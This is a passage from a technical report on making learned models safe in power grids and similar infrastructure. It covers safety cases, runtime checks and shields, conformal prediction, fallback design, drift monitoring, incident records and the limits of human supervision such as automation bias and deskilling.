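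| The data represent the intended use | Data vintages and archived weather forecasts from five years | Rooftop solar has grown since the first of those years |
| The model meets the requirement | Demand exceeded the quantile on 9 of 400 unseen evenings, compared with 14 for the current forecast | The difference may be chance, and only 12 of the evenings were very cold |
| The rest of the system can absorb a bad forecast | Plants that start within ten minutes can supply 500 MW beyond the reserve. Software switches to a simple forecast if the two differ by more than 800 MW | Both forecasts use the same weather forecast |
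| The claim will stay true | Staff check the operating range and recent errors daily | Somebody on every shift needs the authority to stop using the model |

The case needs the fast plants in the fourth row as well as the reserve in the third. The third row's observed rate of 9 in 400, or 2.25%, is low enough to pass, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 3.9%. If none of the nine excesses was above 500 MW, then by the 3/*n* rule the chance of an evening that exhausts both the reserve and the fast plants is below 0.75%. That would still allow nearly three such evenings a year, so the team would have to add protection, such as imports or customers who are paid to cut their demand, and show that it would be available on the same cold evenings.

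Hawkins advises keeping the argument that a system is safe separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' qualifications. When a document mixes the two, readers struggle to find the safety argument.

### The charge of confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) reports her suggestion that they could do harm even if they cost nothing.

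Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes the same review's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. That finding is a good argument against abolishing safety cases, but an organisation with a deadline and no experience of writing them may not prepare one carefully enough.

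Leveson prefers that regulators require a specific process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion, she argues that this avoids the bias because the company does not choose what information to give the regulator. Another participant, Peter Ladkin (2014), asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Leveson's proposal is strongest where engineers already know which tests matter. There is no settled list of tests for learned models on a grid or in a health agency, so somebody has to argue that the chosen tests are sufficient.

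Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the evidence for their value is poor. They reply that the same is true of most safety activities, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. They reject the complaint that teams write safety cases only after finishing the system. This can happen, but the method doesn't require it.

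Other replies try to make challenging the argument part of the work. Hawkins recommends that the team pause after each layer of the argument to look for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past failure of a type claimed to be impossible. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true, as when a test turns out to have used corrected data. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a documented search for such challenges, which it terms defeaters, and proposes a countercase arguing the opposite of the main claim.

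These exercises can suffer from the bias they are meant to correct. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for doubts depends on the reviewers' expertise and can become superficial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, especially the dismissed ones, so that a later reviewer can disagree. Developers can also bias the results through their choice of tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that AI developers may pick tasks less likely to bring out a dangerous ability. Similarly, the vendor of a demand forecast could choose to test it on mild winters.

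The countercase for the demand forecast would argue that the model will leave the grid short of power next winter. Whoever writes the countercase should not report to the developers or to the manager who wants the model installed. That person could start with the 12 very cold evenings, then ask what would happen if the shared weather forecast were five degrees too warm on a night when the fast plants had no gas.

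## Checking a model in use and falling back

A safety case is valid only while its stated conditions hold. The safety case for the demand forecast in the last example covers −5 to 35 °C, so a check has to detect when the temperature reaches 36 °C or a thermometer stops reporting. Teams usually use several layers of checks. Software checks the running model's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler method if a check fails, while slower checks compare forecasts with outcomes over weeks or months.

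### Checking inputs and outputs

Input checks detect values that are missing, out of date or outside the operating range. A broken thermometer that reports 12 °C all day passes a range check, so the software should also confirm that readings change and carry recent timestamps. It should check combinations of values as well, because a temperature of 28 °C and a date in January may each appear in the training data but never together.

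The size of a data fault doesn't reliably show how much it will harm a model's forecasts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that losing a whole group of inputs may have little effect, while a short delay in one other input may seriously degrade a model. A team can measure these effects in advance by removing or delaying each input in past data and checking how much worse the forecasts become. For example, if losing an input adds 5 MW to the average error, the fault only needs to be logged, but a two-hour delay that adds 300 MW should trigger the fallback.

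Output checks are most reliable when they use physical limits, such as the fact that a solar farm can't generate at midnight. Limits based on past experience are riskier. During the Texas freeze of 2021, a check that cut every forecast back to the previous winter record would have hidden almost 10,000 MW of demand. Software should send a forecast that breaks a past record to a person instead of changing it.

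### Shields

A shield predicts the result of a proposed action and, if the action would break a limit, replaces it with a safe one. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on agents that switch lines in a simulated grid. The shield simulates each proposed switch one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the shield replaces the switch with no action.

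In tests on a 14-bus grid that had just lost a line, an agent without a shield lasted an average of 50 steps out of 200. With the shield it lasted 158, but the peak line loading still averaged 114%. A likely reason is that doing nothing is safe only if the grid is already safe, and after an outage a line may already be overloaded. A two-level agent, which chose among predefined switching goals, lasted all 200 steps with a shield. Its peak loading averaged 85%, and the shield stepped in only about once every four runs.

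These results are weak evidence, because they come from one researcher's simulations and the paper is inconsistent about the substitute action. In the main text, the shield searches for the nearest safe action, but in the appendix it substitutes a "do nothing" action. On a larger grid, the agent lasted the full 200 steps in every run even without the shield, so that test shows little about the shield's value.

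A shield that checks only one step ahead is also risky. Suppose a switch leaves a line at 97% of its rating while rising demand adds two percentage points every five minutes. The shield allows the switch, and ten minutes later the line is at 101%, perhaps with no safe action left. A shield should check far enough ahead to confirm that a safe action will remain available.

### Conformal prediction

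A demand forecast can satisfy every physical limit and still be 500 MW wrong. Conformal prediction puts an interval around the forecast, using the model's errors on past data held out of training. Suppose a team sorts 99 of these errors by size and uses the 90th smallest, say 310 MW, as the margin. If tomorrow's forecast is 10,000 MW, the interval runs from 9,690 to 10,310 MW.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain why this interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, and the interval contains the outcome if the error takes one of the lowest 90. With *n* held-out errors and a target miss rate of *α*, the chance of coverage is

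*n*(1 − *α*), rounded up, ÷ (*n* + 1)

The argument does not assume a normal distribution, and it works for any model because the intervals are wider when the model is poor. It does require past and future data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 days is equally likely, so tomorrow is statistically like the held-out days. A heatwave, a lockdown or steady growth in rooftop solar breaks this condition.

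Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all days. If intervals contain the outcome on 95% of mild days but only 45% of very cold ones, and a tenth of days are very cold, overall coverage is 90%. A grid operator should measure coverage separately for the hours when supply is tightest.

Adaptive versions drop the need for exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès update the miss rate used to set the interval after each outcome:

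new *α* = old *α* + *γ* × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and a lower *α* means a wider interval. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.005, the step size in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers *α* by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

This keeps the long-run miss rate close to 10% however the data change, but reaching that rate can take a long time. For these settings, Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* forecasts the miss rate is within 181/*T* of the target. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 forecasts, or about two years of hourly forecasts and 50 years of daily ones. The method will usually do better than this worst case. A larger *γ* shortens the wait but makes the intervals less stable.

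The method could also miss on every evening of a heatwave and make up for it in mild weather. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, note that without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage at every step would require infinitely wide intervals. The adaptive method sometimes produces an infinite interval after a run of misses. With the settings above, 23 consecutive misses from the start would be enough to cause this. No operator can hold infinite reserve, so an infinite interval should trigger the fallback.

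Angelopoulos and colleagues designed a version that also learns patterns in the errors, and applied it retrospectively to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecasts of deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter 2020–21 wave, the hub's 80% ranges contained the outcome only twice. The corrected ranges contained it seven times, partly because the method could learn from errors in other states that winter. This 70% coverage was still below the stated 80%.

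### Passing doubtful cases to an exact solver

Operators can also use a slower, exact method for a model's doubtful cases. Operators checking a grid against the N-1 rule often save time by making a quick estimate for each listed failure and running a full power flow calculation only where the estimate looks worrying. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 1,000 possible failures would overload a line.

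| Highest line loading, by quick estimate | Failures | Real overloads among them |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100% | 50 | 25 |
| 85–100% | 100 | 10 |
| 70–85% | 250 | 4 |
| Below 70% | 600 | 1 |

Running the full calculation only for failures estimated at over 100% takes 50 calculations and misses 15 overloads. A cut-off of 85% takes 150 calculations and misses five, and a cut-off of 70% takes 400 and misses one. Finding the last overload would take another 600 calculations.

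In practice the operator doesn't know the last column. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, proposes estimating it with a random audit. For each new state of the grid, the software

1. scores every failure with a quick estimate
2. runs the full calculation on a random sample of failures
3. starts from the strictest cut-off and loosens it for as long as the sample shows, with 90% confidence, that the share of failures below it that would overload a line is within a set budget
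4. runs the full calculation on every failure above the cut-off and skips the rest, apart from those already in the sample.

Manoharan's quick estimate is a linear calculation, but a learned model could supply the scores. Because the audit samples the grid's current state, the guarantee holds even if current conditions differ from past ones or the estimate is inaccurate. If the estimate is poor, the audit finds overloads and the software checks more cases.

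The table gives the results on three test grids with a budget of 15%.

| Grid | Failures considered | Would overload a line | Received the full calculation | Overloads among skipped failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 300 buses | 268 | 4% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 47% | 0.3% |

The method therefore saved 29 to 75% of the full calculations. (The paper also gives 23% instead of 47% for the largest grid, which doesn't fit that range.)

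The measured results are much better than the guarantee. But on the 300-bus grid, only 4% of failures would overload a line on average, so software that skipped the full calculation for every failure would usually have met the 15% budget. The 0.5% miss rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because it means missing about one of the roughly 11 overloads in each state of the grid. Tightening the budget to 5% raised the share of full calculations to 37%. At 1%, the software had to run the full calculation for every failure, because skipping any would have required over 400 audited failures without an overload, more than the grid has.

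The method's main advantage appeared under distribution shift. On the largest grid under stress, 34% of the failures that the linear estimate classified as safe would have overloaded a line, and adding a 10% safety margin did not help. The figure was 67% with a cut-off calibrated on past data and 1.1% with the audit. On the 300-bus grid, Manoharan also simulated a controller that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule, which raised the share of dangerous failures from 30% to 61%. In response, the software ran the full calculation on 84% of cases, and 4.3% of the failures it skipped were dangerous.

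The guarantee limits how many overloads the software misses but not how serious they are, so Manoharan suggests always checking a fixed list of high-impact failures. The guarantee also doesn't cover voltage problems, which caused the Iberian blackout. The software can't replace full checks where policy requires them for every listed failure. There is little reason to replace them on a small grid, because the full calculations for the 300-bus grid took about 3 seconds and European operators have 15 minutes. Saving time matters more for very large grids or when comparing hundreds of possible actions.

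Several power grid components can fail at once, in far too many combinations to check them all. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) describes a method that generates likely severe combinations and runs full calculations only on those. If 5% of the generated combinations are severe, 59 independent calculations bring the chance of finding none below 5%, and 90 bring it below 1%. Finding one severe combination doesn't mean the method has found them all.

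### Designing the fallback

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled at 14:14. When its main server failed at 14:41, the software moved automatically to a backup server, as designed. But it was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later, according to the official investigation quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 NERC report, adds that FirstEnergy had no system for detecting an alarm failure, so its computer support staff did not know about the problem for 40 minutes. That afternoon a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario.

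A second copy of a learned model would have the same weakness, so the fallback should use a different method and, where possible, different inputs. For example, a forecast that repeats last week's demand needs no weather data. It may also be more accurate after a sudden change, as in the 2021 forecasting competition, where such a rule beat models trained before the pandemic. ECMWF's physics-based model is only a partial fallback for AIFS, its learned model, because both start from the same estimate of the atmosphere.

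The fallback also needs enough capacity for days when it receives far more cases than usual. Suppose a proxy handles 10,000 cases and passes 1% of them to an exact solver that takes half a second per case. The solver needs 50 seconds in total. If a storm raises the share to 30%, the solver needs 25 minutes, and the answers may come too late. The team should test the solver at the storm's workload and decide beforehand which cases it handles first.

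CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, jointly advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to existing safety and incident procedures. The switch is more dependable if the fallback runs all the time, so that a current answer is always ready. A separate computer can send the checking software a test fault every minute and alert staff if it gets no response. This would have exposed the stalled alarms in 2003.

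Switching methods may require changing other settings. If the fallback forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW instead of 200 MW, the reserve in the earlier example has to rise from 392 to 588 MW.

The team also needs a rule for returning to the model, or the software may switch back and forth. For example, it could fall back when the two forecasts differ by more than 800 MW, and return only after the difference has stayed below 400 MW for a day and someone has found the cause. Staff should also use the fallback regularly, perhaps one day a month, because an expired password or a changed data format could otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. Practice also helps them keep the skills to take over.

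### Drift alarms and late outcomes

Some models get worse gradually without failing any single check. The most direct way to detect this is to compare recent errors with those in the safety case, but when the errors being counted are rare, a problem takes a long time to show. Suppose evening demand should exceed a model's 97.5% quantile on one evening in 40, and an alarm sounds if there are at least four such misses in 40 evenings. A sound model has about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm. If the true miss rate has quadrupled to 10%, the chance is still only 58%. Tracking the size of every error, for instance through quantile loss, uses more of the data and will often give an earlier warning.

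A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 18 false alarms a year on a perfectly good model, and staff will soon ignore it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of a false alarm and responds only to shifts that increase the model's errors too much, so unusual but harmless inputs don't set it off.

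Epidemic forecasts are harder to monitor because outcomes arrive late. A forecast that looks far too high on the first evening may prove right once the remaining reports come in.

Late outcomes also slow down adaptive intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a weekly forecast made four weeks ahead behaves like four separate series, each corrected once every four weeks. The paper uses the ratio between the delay and the time past errors remain informative. Four-week-old feedback is still useful if errors tend to persist for eight weeks, but mostly out of date if they persist for only two. In the paper's simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when errors faded steadily and less well when their variability came in bursts.

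*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a way to look for deterioration before outcomes are known, by tracking how much models disagree on new data. Disagreement is a useful warning, but models may also agree because they share a fault. For example, three of the eight climate emulators in AIMIP wrongly simulated cooler land when the sea warmed.

Planners learn whether a climate projection was right only long after they have acted on it. In the meantime, they can set review dates and check whether emissions have left the tested scenarios, whether recent warming has departed from the projected trend, and whether a newer emulator produces a different projection. None of these checks can confirm a projection for the 2070s, so it helps to choose designs that can be changed, such as a flood wall with foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

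### Retraining as a change

Retraining can correct drift, but the retrained model is untested and may have learned something false. During the Texas blackouts, recorded demand fell because operators had cut customers off. A model retrained on those records could learn that extreme cold reduces demand.

A manager can't personally approve every version of a model that is retrained nightly, but can approve the retraining procedure. The approval should specify the code, the inputs and the tests that each new version must pass, including tests on a stored set of the hardest days. The model should go back to staged testing if its inputs, training method or operating range change. The same applies after a supplier's upgrade that changes the data the model receives, such as ECMWF's new IFS version in 2026.

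Small changes can accumulate. If each night's version may differ from the previous one by up to 20 MW, the version in use after 30 nights could differ from the approved one by 600 MW. The tests should therefore compare every new version with the approved one as well as with the previous night's, and the team should keep the approved version ready to reinstall.

### What an incident record must keep

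When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the model received and what happened next. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging inputs, outputs and timestamps, and giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines. For the uses in this report, a complete record needs

- the model version, its training data and the limits in force
- every input as it arrived, with the time of the event and the time of arrival
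- the output, the result of each check, and any action that a shield blocked or substituted
- the action that took effect, who approved or overrode it, and when
- the outcome as first reported and after later corrections
- the time of any switch to the fallback, the reason for it, and who authorised the return.

The organisation should keep the same record for near misses, in which a check caught a dangerous output, because they are more common than accidents and show which protections work. It should store the records on a separate system so that they survive a server failure, and occasionally rerun an old decision from its record to confirm that the output matches the original.

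The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be long enough to investigate a demand forecast. But an engineer who uses an emulator to size a flood wall should keep the record for as long as the wall stands.

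## Keeping people able to supervise

Most fallbacks depend on a person to notice a fault the software missed or take over when it stops. A safety case can include that person as a safeguard only if there is evidence of which faults she catches. A grid operator who expects demand of 9,000 MW on a mild Sunday may well question a forecast of 12,000 MW. But a forecast that is 300 MW too low looks normal, and she wouldn't find the error by paying closer attention.

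Supervisors also reject good outputs. Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them dangerous, and the operator stops 12 of those but also refuses 3% of the 980 sound ones, or about 29. Her supervision is worthwhile if

dangerous proposals stopped × harm of each > sound proposals refused × cost of each refusal

Here a dangerous proposal must do at least 2.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is almost certainly true of a switching action that could start a cascade, but may not be true of small corrections to a demand forecast.

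A team can measure the catch rate by planting wrong proposals in simulator exercises. If staff catch 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is 36% to 81%, so a cautious team would assume in its safety case that staff catch about a third.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a switching operation that overloads a line. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software raised no alert.

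Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice fixed a mistake in 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was correct, so experts gave in to wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting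 errors larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A control-room screen that lets operators accept a proposal with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would encourage the same behaviour.

Much of the research involves people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine had also done this, and they found much weaker effects.

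*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake in it.

### Skill loss

Deskilling is a decline in people's ability to do a task unaided after relying on software for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study with direct evidence of it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4%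 to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but had no significant lasting gain or loss.

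For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This result is consistent with a modest loss but hard to reconcile with the 31% fall in odds in Poland. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

Grid operators may be more vulnerable to losing their skills than these doctors, who still carried out each examination themselves. An operator whose assistant proposes every switching action could go months without working one out alone, and then have to do it in an emergency.

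### How human–AI teams perform

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

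The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
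| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, supervisors add the least when a model outperforms them, which is also when organisations have the most reason to install it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers and found the same pattern as with older systems. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included AI alone, they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although other factors may explain this correlation. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

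Trials with doctors give similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI help improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not clearly outscore AI alone in either trial.

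These averages are weak evidence about rare, severe errors. An operator who makes routine decisions slightly worse but prevents one blackout is still worth having. To justify her role, an organisation needs evidence that she would prevent a blackout.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Agencies can still adopt tools they should have rejected by arguing that a person will catch the mistakes. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the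 planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

Defenders of oversight reply that his evidence counts only against badly designed supervision. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that supervisors can be effective when they have enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Dropping the requirement for human oversight would also leave some flawed systems in use with nobody entitled to stop them.

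This is a good reason to keep oversight requirements, including the EU AI Act's, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. If an operator can't show which errors its supervisors catch, it should judge the model as if nobody were supervising it.

### Assistants that propose switching actions

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, used by the Dutch grid operator TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It gives operators evidence for and against several ways of rearranging the grid, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This should discourage both blind acceptance and blanket refusal, because operators have to compare the options. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool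 showed simple switching could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%. However, the tool covered only eight substations and was fast enough only for day-ahead planning, though that at least gives operators time to check its suggestions.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that runs until March 2027, is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetwORK operation* describes three arrangements the project is studying: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with methods for measuring operators' workload and trust. These methods will be more useful to buyers once there are results from working operators.

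The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, includes software that tries to predict when its switching agent will fail. Bessa (2026) said in *AINETUS* that partners planned to combine the components at the French operator RTE in April 2026. The software is now open source, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of its use cases is alerting the operator when the AI has too little data to act alone.

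Such warnings have to be selective. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RTE's 2021 contest, which rewarded agents for calling an operator early enough before a failure, and more if they identified the right area. A limited "attention budget" stopped agents from scoring well by calling constantly.

It is unclear how much machine learning adds to these assistants. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes an entry in an AI4REALNET contest on a simulated 118-bus grid. A learned component for proposing actions improved the score too little for the test to detect, and the best learned method of valuing actions tied with a hand-designed ranking. The entry's developers caution that these results don't apply to learned control in general. Buyers should still ask how a learned system compares with hand-designed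 rules, because operators can check such rules more easily.

### Language models in control rooms

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory designed eGridGPT to answer operators' questions in ordinary language. It can also write code to run conventional grid software and then interpret the results, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses live measurements, tests eGridGPT's suggestions before the operator decides. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes offer a more limited assistant, GridCompanion, which helps staff with analysis but does not intervene in grid operation, according to VDE (2026), a German engineering association.

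*PS-HalluBench* (2026) tested ten language models on 200 power-system questions designed to expose errors such as inventing connections between components, miscalculating, recommending actions that break operating limits, and answering confidently when essential information is missing. Giving the models results from a power flow solver and a verified map of the grid made their answers more reliable. An operator could use the same solver to catch an action that breaks a limit, but might not notice an invented connection unless the screen also showed the real ones.

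Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services are working on neuro-symbolic tools, which combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to reduce such errors. AZoM reports that they will test scenarios in PNNL's control centre, and that a PNNL researcher wants to avoid overwhelming operators with information. An earlier PNNL experiment supports involving experts. In PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), an algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid had a confidence score of 85%, but experts' own confidence scores predicted behaviour that the algorithm's scores could not.

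None of this shows whether operators make fewer serious mistakes with an assistant. A grid study could test this with the design used in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which divided 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four equal groups in a simulated plant control room and gave only one group AI support. The grid study would need experienced operators and an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

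### Hurricane forecasters and Melissa

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center are better placed to supervise AI than most control-room staff. They issue full forecasts every six hours, can compare models built in different ways, and learn within days how accurate each was.

Hurricane Melissa tested forecasters' judgement in October 2025. In a public discussion of the forecast, the forecaster on duty noted that roughly 40 of the 50 forecasts in Google DeepMind's ensemble had Melissa reaching category 5, the highest class. He was not yet ready to predict category 5 because the storm's track was uncertain, but he did predict very rapid strengthening. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October as a category 5 hurricane.

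The AI guidance was right about the storm's strength, but one storm isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster was wrong to be cautious. The centre would have to compare its official forecasts with the AI and physics-based guidance for every storm on which they differed. It does have good reason to give the AI more weight on tracks. In a preliminary tally of the 2025 Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, Google's model had an average five-day track error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model.

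Forecasters in 2026 still have reason to consult physics-based models when predicting storm strength, because the forecasts in WeatherNext 3's ensemble generally vary too little. If 80% of them show a category 5 storm, the true chance could be noticeably different.

### Analysts and machine-ranked alerts

Public-health analysts have been most useful when they had information the software lacked, such as the ProMED editor's tip about Wuhan or the pressure on hospitals that WHO staff considered alongside an algorithm's alert levels.

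Analysts also need a list short enough to read. In the Robert Koch Institute's comparison, the usual sources produced about 81 articles a day and the wider selection about 2,540. At ten seconds per article, screening takes 14 minutes for the first list and seven hours for the second. Because most alerts are false, an analyst with the longer list would spend nearly the whole day dismissing articles and have little time to investigate a real outbreak.

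### A time budget for one shift

To supervise a model usefully, people need enough time, a manageable number of alerts, information independent of the model, the authority to refuse its recommendations, and practice working without it. A time budget shows whether an operator's workload leaves enough time for supervision. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators receive about 1,000 alarms on an average day. In the example, one operator is assumed to receive half of these during a 12-hour shift, and the other figures are invented.

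| Use of the shift | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Handover, calls, switching orders and reports | 240 |
| Breaks | 60 |
| 500 alarms at 20 seconds each | 167 |
| Practice without the assistant | 30 |
| Time kept free for disturbances | 120 |
| Left for checking the assistant's proposals | 103 |
| Total | 720 |

If a proper check takes six minutes, the operator has time to review 17 proposals. An assistant that makes one every 15 minutes produces 48 in 12 hours, which leaves about two minutes for each. The team should restrict the assistant to its most valuable proposals or add staff, because an operator told to work faster would end up approving proposals without checking them properly.

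Operators have much less time for each alarm in an emergency. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the Texas freeze of 2021. With 50,000 in a shift, an operator who did nothing else would have less than a second for each. Software that groups related alarms would help most at such times, but it could also hide an important one, so the most serious types should always reach the operator directly. Operators already have eight monitors on average, so an assistant should replace some of their displays instead of adding another.

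For high-risk decisions, the operator should see the measured flows and form her own view before the model's proposal appears. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. Explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they helped when checking the output was easy compared with doing the whole task. A solver's result for the proposed switch is therefore more useful than a fluent written justification.

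Refusing a model's proposal should take no more effort than accepting it, and managers should not penalise an operator for a reasonable refusal that turns out unnecessary. If operators almost never refuse, the model may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking. Planting errors in simulator exercises can help show which is true.

Practice becomes more important as the model improves, because operators see fewer real errors. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 17 in each of 150 shifts a year, she will see only two or three real errors a year. The half-hour per shift in the budget gives her 75 hours a year to divide between working without the assistant and finding planted errors. Talkington (2025), in *VArsity*, describes a similar exercise at Georgia Tech, where power-engineering students had to find, explain and correct mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

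New operators need this practice most. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes language-model assistants that let trainees explore how a grid behaves without first mastering each simulation tool. This could speed up training, but trainees should also learn to run at least one power flow tool themselves so that they can check the assistant independently.

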